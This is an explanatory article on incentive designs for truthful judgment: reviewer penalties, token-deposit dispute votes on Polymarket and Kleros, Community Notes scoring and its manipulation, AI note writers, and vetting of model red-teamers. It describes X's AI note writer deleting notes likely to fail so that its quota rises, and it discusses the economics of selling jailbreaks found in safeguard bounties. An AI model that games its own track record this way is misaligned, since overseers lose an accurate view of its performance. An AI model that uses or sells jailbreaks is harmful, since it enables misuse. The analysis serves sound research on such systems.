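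Organisers could deduct points for poor reviews that don't justify rejecting the reviewer's own paper. If the authors complained about a review, and nearly all the other reviewers and the area chair agreed that it was unacceptable, the reviewer would lose a few points and could appeal. Smaller penalties can deter as much as large ones if organisers use them more often. Suppose chairs currently reject a reviewer's paper for one bad review in 200. The average penalty per bad review would be the same if they instead applied a penalty one-twentieth as large to one bad review in ten.

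Zhong accepts that some of these decisions would be wrong, and argues that wrongly deducting a few points does little harm. A bigger risk may be that reviewers won't vote against each other. Requesters on Mechanical Turk avoided rejecting bad work because rejections took time and led to disputes, and reviewers would have the same reasons to let a poor review pass.

The scheme would ban selling or giving away points, since a researcher's balance is supposed to show what that person has done. Limits on how many reviews count would discourage bulk reviewing, and rising point requirements would stop anyone from claiming too many favours. A related token scheme for journals allows some transfers between researchers, which its designers admit could encourage people to list supporters as fake co-authors. Even a ban on transfers wouldn't stop a professor from earning points for reviews written by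 a student or a chatbot.

Kim, Lee and Lee prefer rewards to penalties. They would give the top 10 and 30 percent of reviewers digital badges for their academic profiles, along with a public record of their reviewing and a score based on the later influence of the papers they reviewed. Authors' ratings of reviews would help decide who earned a badge. Authors tend to rate a review as more helpful when it recommends acceptance, so the proposal splits each review in two. Authors would read and rate the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions before seeing the weaknesses and the score.

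This protects critical reviewers from revenge, but it asks authors to judge a review before they have read its most important part. Zhong objects that reviewers would write vague summaries and inflated praise. A badge is also a weaker incentive than a paper. Several conferences already offer more than a badge. ICML, for example, gives free registration to the top 25 percent of its reviewers, but even that is a weak incentive for a researcher who wants to spend the week improving their own paper.

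### Whether reviewing improved

The only before-and-after figure on review quality comes from CVPR. Ramos reports that the share of reviews rated "below expectations" fell from 9 to 6 percent in 2025. With 13,008 papers and at least three reviews each, that would mean about 1,200 fewer poor reviews than at the old rate. But CVPR made several changes that year. It required authors to review, threatened them with forfeiting their papers, and tripled the share of reviewers honoured as outstanding, from 2 to 6 percent. Area chairs may also have become more reluctant to criticise a review because they knew their opinions could now contribute to a serious penalty.

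No conference seems to have published comparable figures on lateness, or on whether punished reviewers offended again. The number of rejected papers can't show whether the penalties work, because a conference that looks harder for violations will find more of them.

ICML's experiment assigned different rules to similar reviewers in the same year, which suggests that conferences can run controlled tests of such measures. Zhong thinks they can't, because nobody can rerun the same conference under different rules. An earlier trial at ICLR, another large conference, improved reviews without any penalty. It randomly gave some reviewers automated comments on their drafts. Of those who received them, 27 percent revised their reviews, and the revised reviews were more informative in blind comparisons.

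A conference could test NeurIPS's milder penalty in the same way, by telling a random half of its authors that they won't see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished reviewing, and showing the other half theirs as usual. The organisers could then compare how many reviews each half submitted late, and ask experienced reviewers to judge a sample without knowing which half each review came from. If the first half submitted more reviews on time but the reviews were worse, the threat would have made reviewers more punctual but less careful.

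## Token deposits behind votes on disputed facts

Conference organisers can read a review and decide whether the reviewer broke a rule. Some cryptocurrency projects try to settle disputed facts without such a judge. They hold a vote, require every voter to lock up a deposit, and take part of the deposit from voters in the minority.

A cryptocurrency token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronized. The ledger can also run small programs that hold tokens and pay them out under fixed rules, so no company has to hold the money. Such a program can check that a payment arrived, but not who won an election. Somebody has to enter that result, and a false answer sends the money to the wrong people.

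### How the votes work

On the betting site Polymarket, a "Yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a bet is ready to settle, someone proposes the answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. A challenger has to put up an equal bond. If the dispute continues, it goes to the holders of a token called UMA, who vote over two to four days. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy another holder's vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

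UMA weights votes by the number of tokens each voter has locked up. When it introduced its present voting system in 2023, it set the penalty for missing a vote or choosing an answer other than the winning one at 0.1 percent of the voter's locked tokens. The penalty goes to those who voted with the majority.

Kleros, launched in 2018, uses juries to settle disputes such as whether a freelancer delivered the agreed work. It draws jurors at random from people who have locked up its token, and those who lock up more are more likely to be chosen. Jurors who vote for the winning side share a fee and the tokens that the other jurors forfeit. The losing party can pay to appeal to a jury about twice the size, so a case might go from three jurors to seven and then fifteen.

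Neither system needs to identify its voters. Splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts gives their owner no more votes than keeping them in one. Sybil identities are therefore free to create but add no influence, though they can still hide how many tokens one person controls.

### When the wrong answer pays

Suppose a juror earns $20 for voting with the majority and loses $100 for voting against it. The juror has read the evidence and knows that the right answer is No, but a misleading headline is going round, and there seems to be a 90 percent chance that most jurors will vote Yes. If one vote won't change the result, the juror can expect

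- from voting Yes: 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8
- from voting No: 0.1 × $20 − 0.9 × $100 = −$88.

The false answer pays $96 more than the true one. In the earlier formula, the price of corruption is negative because the vote is more likely to convict an honest juror than a dishonest one, so someone would have to pay this juror $96 to tell the truth. A larger deposit widens the gap, which reaches $816 at a deposit of $1,000.

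With the same sums, a juror who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that most people will vote truthfully can expect to do $96 better by voting truthfully too. The designers rely on jurors having this kind of confidence, because they expect the truth to serve as a Schelling point. The term is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Terminal because they thought others would. For jurors voting on the score of a football match, the true score is an equally obvious choice.

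Other bets have no obvious answer. One Polymarket bet, with over $200 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some bettors considered a suit and others didn't, and UMA's voters decided on No. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the backlash from traders and reports that UMA's co-founder denied manipulation. A voter on a question like this can do little except guess how the others will vote.

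### A bribe that may cost nothing

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheap way to corrupt such votes, which Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose voters receive a reward P for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises P plus a small extra amount ε to everyone who votes falsely, but only if the false answer loses.

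| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely, no bribe | You vote falsely, bribe promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote truthfully | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others vote falsely | 0 | P | P |

If P is $20 and ε is $1, a voter who expects the truth to win gets $20 for voting truthfully and $21 for lying. A voter who expects the lie to win gets nothing for voting truthfully and $20 for lying. Lying pays more in both cases. If everyone reasons this way, the lie wins and the briber owes nothing.

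Voters only have to believe that the briber will compensate them if the attack fails, not that it will succeed. The briber can lock the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically once the votes are public. With 101 voters, at most 50 can lie and still lose, so $1,050 would be enough to cover every payment the briber could owe.

One proposed defence is to let each round of voting decide whom to reward for the previous round, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round as well. Buterin found this fragile because, if voters expect a briber to actually pay to take over some distant round, voters in the round before it have a reason to go along, as do voters in each earlier round back to the present. Corrupting thousands of rounds would then cost little more than corrupting one. Kleros's appeals use a related idea, since the final jury's verdict determines which earlier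 jurors lose their tokens. The appeals at least force a briber to budget for larger juries.

The developer Paul Sztorc suggested another defence, which is to require a large deposit and take more of it from the minority the closer the vote is. If voters on the losing side of a close vote forfeit $1,000, the briber has to promise each of them more than $1,020. Promising 50 voters $1,021 each requires $51,050 instead of $1,050. The briber still gets all of it back if the lie wins, so the deposit stops only bribers who can't raise the money.

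Voters could also try to exploit the briber by each lying with a probability of 49 percent. The truth would usually win, and the liars would collect the bribe. But each voter would gain more by lying every time, so the plan fails.

The argument assumes that voters care only about money and that no single vote matters much. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin had survived despite being open to the same kind of bribe, perhaps because it had enough altruistic participants to make attackers doubt they would succeed. He thought token votes might also work in practice, even if they were unsound in theory.

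### The Ukraine minerals bet

In March 2025, Polymarket had a bet, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Between 24 and 25 March the price of a Yes share rose from 9 cents to $1, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* (2025). Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Somebody had proposed Yes as the outcome, somebody else challenged it, and UMA's voters upheld it. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the bet's deadline.

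Reports blamed a "whale", someone who holds a great many tokens. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays an allegation that one person cast 5 million tokens, about 25 percent of the votes, from three wallets (accounts that hold tokens). *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* names a voter with about 1.3 million tokens and adds that none of the participants seems to have made much money from the bet.

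Polymarket called the episode unprecedented and admitted that the bet had settled too soon. But according to cryptonewz's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025), it defended the voting process and said this was not a "market failure". It refused to refund the losers.

An answer needs 65 percent of the vote to pass, so a holder with 25 percent couldn't have settled the bet alone. Other voters must have misread the evidence, had their own reasons to prefer Yes, or followed the large holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, cites this bet as a case where voters might have feared opposing a large holder who had visibly backed the wrong answer. The rules penalised the people who voted No. If the vote had gone the other way, the owner of 5 million tokens would have lost only 5,000, a penalty of 0.1 percent.

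### Nine wallets

When *SoK* appeared, the five largest UMA wallets had 45.6 percent of the votes and the largest 13 had more than 65 percent, enough to pass any answer they agreed on. According to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*, nine wallets cast about half the votes used to settle Polymarket disputes over three years. The real concentration may be higher, because one person can own several wallets.

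More money now depends on these voters. In April 2026, they settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace between the United States and Iran went into dispute because the bet required a "permanent" agreement and the two countries had announced an interim one, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

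*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. This doesn't show that those voters were dishonest or that their votes changed the result, but a voter who has bet $50,000 on Yes has little reason to worry about a penalty of 0.1 percent. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation.

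One advantage of concentrated token ownership is that large holders have more reason to protect the system, unless they have bet even more against it. UMA's designers expect a corrupt verdict to lower the token's price, which would hurt the voters responsible. If a scandal wiped $10 million off the value of all UMA tokens, someone who owned a quarter of them would lose $2.5 million, while someone who owned a thousandth would lose only $10,000 and might accept a bribe of that size. *SoK* warns that a successful attack could also make the next one cheaper by lowering the token's price.

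### How much has to be at stake

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, calculate how large voters' deposits must be to make an attack unprofitable. If attackers could gain G from a false result and need a share s of the votes, the voters together must have at least G/s at stake. For a gain of $6.5 million and UMA's 65 percent threshold, that is $10 million. The same money can't back two bets at once, so a voter with $1 million locked up could provide the $600,000 that one bet needs, but not $600,000 for each of two simultaneous bets.

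The team compared this requirement with the tokens UMA voters held during 3,029 past disputes. In 24 of them, the requirement exceeded the voters' combined holdings. The calculation counts all the money still staked on a bet as the attackers' possible gain, which overstates what most attackers could collect. But it also assumes that attackers would lose their whole stake, while UMA takes nothing from voters who win. A corrupt majority decides what counts as true, so it has no chance of being detected, and the size of its deposit makes no difference.

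To fix this, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* adds a second stage. For a limited time after a vote, anyone can post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to check the result. The reviewer can confiscate the stakes of voters who backed a provably false answer and use them to compensate the losers, but doesn't reverse the result. In simulations where checking the facts cost a voter about $1, rewards of $120 or less attracted enough voters for 99 percent of the bets that could be secured. The security proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer is always right. It also excludes ambiguous bets, like the one about the suit, which have no provably false answer to punish.

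AI models could make it cheaper to review disputed decisions a second time. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed bets and told them to search only for information available before UMA's decision. The best three agreed with UMA in 88 to 90 percent of cases. The test measured agreement with UMA rather than accuracy, so a model that correctly answered No on the minerals deal would have been marked wrong.

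### Budish's limit, and when deposits get round it

The economist Eric Budish described the underlying problem in his 2018 paper *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*. Bitcoin has no deposits. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments to the ledger, and the winner receives a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same coins twice.

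Since anybody can become a miner, spending on computing rises until it roughly equals the reward. If each block pays $100,000, miners together spend about $100,000 on it. If an attacker has to match that spending for ten blocks, the attack costs $1 million and is worthwhile whenever it would gain more than that. To be safe against a gain of $10 million, the network has to pay $1 million for every block, including those nobody attacks. The running cost of security therefore grows in proportion to what an attacker could steal.

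This result assumes that the attacker can rent the equipment or use it again, that the currency keeps its value, and that no court or police intervene. If an attack ruined the currency, the attacker's own coins and equipment would lose value too. That would deter a thief, but it would also hurt every honest owner and suit a saboteur who wanted the currency to collapse.

A deposit could be cheaper because, although it must be large, honest owners get it back. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) ask when a blockchain can make an attack expensive by punishing only the attackers. Their answer depends on how reliably participants can communicate and whether the honest ones stay online.

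If honest participants may go offline, no system can guarantee this against an attacker with half the resources. One of two equally large groups could pretend that it never heard from the other and keep its own version of the ledger. When it later publishes that version, newcomers can't tell which group lied, so any rule that punishes the guilty group would in some other case punish the innocent one.

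If honest participants stay online but messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, an attacker with a third of the resources can escape punishment. The attacker may have sold everything before the others can compare what they have seen. Budish and colleagues construct a system that can punish any attacker with less than two-thirds of the deposits, provided that honest participants are always online and messages arrive within a known time. Its participants need proof of guilt before the attacker can withdraw the money, and they have to agree on the confiscation.

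The proof is easier to get for an attack on a blockchain than for a false vote on a disputed fact. The attacker has to sign two contradictory versions of the ledger, and anyone can see both signatures. Someone who votes Yes on the minerals deal signs only one statement, and nothing else on the ledger contradicts it. To show that the vote was false, somebody has to read the news and convince others.

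### UMA brings back credentials

On 6 August 2025, five months after the Ukraine vote, UMA approved a restriction on who could propose answers. Polymarket began to enforce it on 5 September. For bets where Polymarket chooses to apply it, only wallets on an approved list may propose. To qualify, a wallet must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, at least 95 percent of them accurate. UMA updates the list every month and removes wallets that no longer qualify. The list grew from 37 wallets in September to 177 in November, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

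The bond alone had not kept careless people out. Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle* traces the change partly to two proposers who lost a combined $32,250 in disputes, equal to 43 ordinary bonds. The new rule keeps the bond, requires a good record as a credential, and makes the right to propose revocable.

The 95 percent threshold matches Mechanical Turk's default, but this record should be more informative because anyone who successfully challenges a wrong proposal receives part of the proposer's bond. Mechanical Turk requesters gained almost nothing by rejecting bad work.

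UMA reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month, compared with August. There was no control group, and the mix of bets may have changed. According to Polymarket Guide, a member of UMA's team said the listed wallets had already made 96 percent of proposals in the previous three months. If the list alone explains the fall in errors, the other 4 percent of proposals must have contained most of the mistakes and been wrong about 35 times as often as the rest. That is possible, since UMA chose the listed wallets for their accuracy. Critics replied that most of the listed wallets were bots, which submit easy answers in bulk.

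The list would probably have made the premature proposal on the minerals deal less likely, but it doesn't restrict the voters who upheld that proposal. Anyone can still challenge an answer, even a correct one, so a group with enough tokens could put up a bond, force a vote and win it.

### Locked tokens behind AI training data

Reppo, a cryptocurrency project, wants to use token votes to produce training data for AI. Its *Stake-Assured Human Feedback* describes how people receive votes by locking up Reppo's token for a period they choose, with more votes for larger and longer deposits. Voters support or oppose datasets and individual submissions according to how useful they expect each to be. Votes cast early in a round count for more, which is meant to reward independent judgement over copying. Developers can then train on the votes as preference data.

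Reppo claims that in well-designed markets this can find useful data faster than paying raters a flat rate. It gives no figures on data quality and no comparison with ordinary labelling. It acknowledges that locked money is no substitute for knowledge. Each dataset's owner decides who may take part and what standard to apply, so somebody still has to check credentials to establish that raters have the right expertise.

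The description includes no rule that voters forfeit tokens for careless or false votes, so the locked tokens are not a bond in the usual sense. Someone who locks up $1,000 for a year and could have earned 5 percent elsewhere gives up $50, however they vote. Bad data might lower the token's price, but a small holder would bear only a tiny part of that loss. A saboteur can gain more influence over the model by locking up more tokens, and can get them back at the end.

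Making raters forfeit part of their deposit when they vote against the majority would create a different problem, because it would penalize honest disagreement. If careful raters split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers and 101 of them vote, the more popular answer wins about 98 percent of the time, and around 40 careful raters lose part of their deposits. Raters would soon learn to choose what most people choose, and the developer would no longer find out that 40 percent preferred the other answer.

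A trusted reviewer could instead decide who forfeits a deposit, using only pairs with a clear right answer. But with such a reviewer, delayed pay would serve the same purpose without requiring a token or giving the richest raters the most votes.

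## Community Notes: the right to write, earned and lost by rating

The social network X also asks its users to settle disputed claims, but it takes no deposits. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X uses a published algorithm to determine from these ratings whether to show the note to everyone under the post. The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and now has over a million contributors, according to Columbia Journalism Review. X doesn't pay them, so the main thing they can lose is the right to write notes.

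### Earning the right to write

To join Community Notes, a person must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Newcomers can only rate notes. Their Rating Impact score goes up when they rate a note before it has a status and their rating matches the status it later receives. It goes down if the note receives the opposite status. They can write notes once the score reaches 5, as Social Media Today reported when the rule was new. Little of the work newcomers do to qualify is wasted, because the programme needs ratings anyway.

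Writers lose the right to write notes if at least three of their five latest notes end up Not Helpful. They can earn it back by rating notes, and the score they need goes up each time they lose it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the human-written notes that enough people have rated, about 9 percent end up Not Helpful. At that rate, a writer has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting three or more Not Helpful notes in any given five. The chance is 50 percent for a writer whose notes end up Not Helpful half the time.

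However, most notes never receive a status. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9 percent were Helpful, 4.0 percent were Not Helpful, and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. A misleading note that few people rate therefore doesn't count against its writer.

The project said in December 2022 that making newcomers earn the right to write notes had raised average note quality so much that it would apply the rule to existing contributors too, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. The rule may have kept poor writers out, or rating may have taught newcomers what a good note looks like. Writers with enough notes rated Helpful also become "top writers", who can see which posts other users want notes on. Only 3.5 percent of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified.

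### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. It predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating across the platform, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a learned axis of disagreement, and i_n is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. It is given no information about anyone's politics, but the axis it learns usually runs from left to right. To appear in public, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and must also pass some other tests.

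Suppose μ is 0.2 and four raters of average generosity judge a note. Three are on the left, at −0.5, and rate it Helpful. One is on the right, at +0.5, and rates it Not Helpful. The note has 75 percent approval, but the values that fit these ratings are i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −1:

- left: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1
- right: 0.2 + 0.3 + (0.5 × −1) = 0

The score of 0.3 is too low for the note to be published. If a hundred more people at −0.5 rate the note Helpful, the score stays at 0.3, because the formula already predicts their approval. If the rater on the right also chooses Helpful, f_n becomes 0 and i_n rises to 0.8. A large group on one side therefore can't get a note published just by voting together.

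The example leaves out a penalty that pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With k real ratings, it multiplies the score by k/(k + 8.97). The unanimous note would score 0.25 with four ratings and need nine to reach 0.40.

Because of the penalty, a Helpful rating can push a borderline note below the threshold. Each extra rating raises the total evidence the note needs by 0.40, but a Helpful rating from someone whose usual rating is 0.7 adds only 0.3.

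### Manufacturing agreement

The formula infers a rater's position from past ratings, so a saboteur could run accounts that seem to disagree with each other and then have them all support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with X's public data. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes, and a fifth was an intern there. After rating 100 notes each, the simulated accounts held positions across most of the axis. Fewer than ten false ratings could then raise the scores of 7.0 to 10.7 percent of recent below-median notes above 0.40, depending on how extreme the accounts' positions were. No note that already scored low enough to be Not Helpful could be raised this way.

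The estimated cost was $30.50 per note, with $30 for ten phone plans at $3 a month and 50 cents for time. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has accounts old enough to join. It also leaves out X's other safeguards. X checks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and it requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side. A bad note that becomes public also attracts honest raters, who may vote it back down.

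X has since begun asking some contributors to rate particular notes, and it withholds Helpful status if their ratings give a very different score from everyone's ratings combined. Like random reviewer assignment at conferences, this limits the influence of dishonest raters without identifying them. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000, which a government could still afford.

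Saboteurs may find it easier to suppress a good note than to promote a bad one. In simulations with artificial raters, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that bad raters could make the algorithm's decisions much worse even if they made up only 5 to 20 percent of the total. Coordinated raters could completely suppress the notes they targeted while hardly affecting the rest.

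People also appear to have tried this on the real platform. After a note on a post by the account Shadow of Ezra reached Helpful status, the account asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. The note lost that status about a day later. Researchers at the Tow Center, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests the appeal worked, but notes also lose Helpful status when ordinary users disagree with the first raters. Checks for fake accounts wouldn't stop such a campaign, because the subscribers are presumably real people.

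### Notes that arrive late or never

These precautions also hold back good notes. Laprevotte reports that only about 9 percent of notes appear in public, and that they appear on average 26 hours after the post. By then, most people who will see the post have already seen it. Earlier research found that a note cuts reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10 percent if it appears after about 48 hours.

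Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed the main algorithm's other tests but scored below 0.40. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Many will never get them, since 44 percent of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes X already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule published 75 percent of the notes that X had published, typically about an hour earlier, and 35,945 that X had not. Raters whose opinions X had requested judged these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. A replay can't show how manipulators would respond to the new rule.

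Long waits may also drive writers away. People whose first note became Helpful were far more likely to write again, although they may have been better or keener writers to begin with. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that 46 percent of those who wrote in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, and 29 percent after two years. These figures don't separate people who lost the right to write from those who lost interest. Comparing writers who had two Not Helpful notes out of five with writers who had three would better show whether losing the right makes people more careful or makes them leave.

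### Outvoted but right

A rater who wants to earn the right to write notes has a reason to predict the final verdict instead of giving an honest opinion. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this by comparing ratings before and after X introduced Rating Impact in September 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained were closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it Helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

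Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. In their model, a rater reports a weighted average of a private opinion and the expected verdict. Someone who thinks a note deserves a 1, expects the verdict to be 0 and gives both equal weight will report 0.5. But the link between viewpoint and rating would also weaken if the rule had made people less partisan, which would be an improvement. X also relaxed its definition of Helpful around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. The researchers call some of the comparisons descriptive and say they don't identify the cause.

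The rule also spares some raters in the minority, because ratings affect a rater's score only if the note receives a status. In the four-rater example, the person on the right disagreed with three others and lost nothing, because the note stayed at 0.3. A token voter on the losing side would have forfeited part of a deposit. Community Notes mainly penalises people who disagree with both sides, including an epidemiologist who spots an error in a note that everybody else finds convincing. A few such ratings would do little harm to an established rater, but they could keep a newcomer from writing notes.

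Leaving contested notes out of people's records has a drawback. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) analysed a year of X's data in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* and concluded that the features that make the system credible also limit its effectiveness on polarising topics. An AI developer who scored raters this way would count only pairs of answers on which people who usually disagree had made the same choice. Raters could then be honest about the other pairs without risking their jobs, but a saboteur could also lie about those pairs without risk.

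Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more influence to raters whose past ratings fit the formula closely, even if they usually disagree with the majority. This reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent. The change removes the reward for guessing the verdict, but it would also give more influence to a saboteur who behaves predictably. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) also proposes giving better raters more weight, since the current formula treats all raters equally after adjusting for their viewpoints.

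### Software with a writing quota

X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. Outside developers can run them, but only people can rate notes. An AI writer needs an account with a verified email address and phone number, and must submit 50 test notes. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a check for abuse. Another model predicts whether people would find the notes helpful. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 had published notes. Only five had failed the helpfulness check. Most of the others had stopped before submitting 50 notes or had passed without publishing.

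A human writer either has the right to write or doesn't, but an AI writer has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful ones, divided by all notes that count. If 18 of an AI writer's last 100 notes were Helpful and three were Not Helpful, its hit rate is 15 percent, which allows 200 notes a day. With eight Not Helpful notes, the rate would be 10 percent and the quota 50. The limit would drop to five a day if three of its last five notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, and to two a day if eight of the last ten were. The quota recovers as better notes replace the bad ones in the record.

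Tying the right to write notes to ratings suits software, which can write hundreds of notes a day, because a quota limits the damage while raters judge their quality. But it may not stop a determined operator for long. A new account needs another phone number and 50 more test notes, which a program can write quickly. The operator also loses some time because X limits new AI writers to ten notes a day at first.

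For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum scored the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But only 13 percent of the AI notes earned Helpful status, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings.

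Software can also protect its record by monitoring ratings more closely than most people would have the patience to. X's own AI writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes those that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. A deleted note still counts towards the total, but it can no longer become Not Helpful. In the example above, deleting the eight bad notes in time would raise the hit rate from 10 to 18 percent and the quota from 50 notes a day to 380. Deletion saves raters' time, but it also removes correct notes that the first few raters dislike. X trained this writer on what raters had approved before, which built in the conformity that a human writer might adopt to protect the right to write.

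In June 2026, X's AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those rated Helpful. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs all six AI accounts that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, say that its writer faces the same entry test, quota and human raters as any other. But X also writes those rules and can change them if its own writer starts to lose notes.

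## Vetted red-teamers and model access that can be withdrawn

Red-teamers still know how to break a model after they lose access to it, whereas Community Notes writers can't publish more notes once they lose the right to write them. Some red-teamers also use models before release or with safeguards loosened. Developers therefore vet red-teamers more closely at the start than X vets its volunteers, and keep the power to withdraw their access.

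### How developers choose outside testers

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is a pool of experts it can call on to test a new model, or one subject area in a released model. According to OpenAI, members work for pay under a non-disclosure agreement. The company chooses people for each project based on fit, and says it emphasises new perspectives in later rounds. The network no longer takes applications. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* separately invited safety researchers to apply to try its next models.

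Bounties pay for results instead of time. Anthropic first ran an invite-only bounty programme for faults in its models' safeguards, then let people apply. It later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased safety system, if the jailbreak could help someone misuse the model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. Anthropic started that round with researchers from the previous one.

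Suppose a tester finds such a jailbreak and a criminal offers $40,000 for it. Selling it would earn the tester $15,000 more than reporting it. If the tester also expects $30,000 from future invitations, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to make the sale unattractive. But the tester could report the fault, collect the bounty and sell the jailbreak before the developer fixes it. The sale would then add the full $40,000, so losing $30,000 of future work wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. If the developer could also take back the bounty, a detection chance of about 73 percent would be enough.

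Organisations test models too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with OpenAI to find security faults in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Good credentials don't rule out accidents. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills for it, had meant to keep its exercises offline, but a configuration mistake let the models access the internet. The threat of losing a contract may make a tester more careful, but it can't prevent every unintentional mistake.

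### Looser safeguards for verified users

A model that refuses to discuss attacks on computers is harder for criminals to misuse, but it is also less useful to someone defending a hospital network. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate biology research. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now loosen some safeguards for users they have verified. Most of these users are testing other software rather than the model itself, but the developer still has to decide whom to trust.

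OpenAI started its security programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work that is open to individuals and a Red tier for more advanced testing that only organisations can apply for. OpenAI requires further approval for its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber and forbids users to resell or share access.

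Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Most users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

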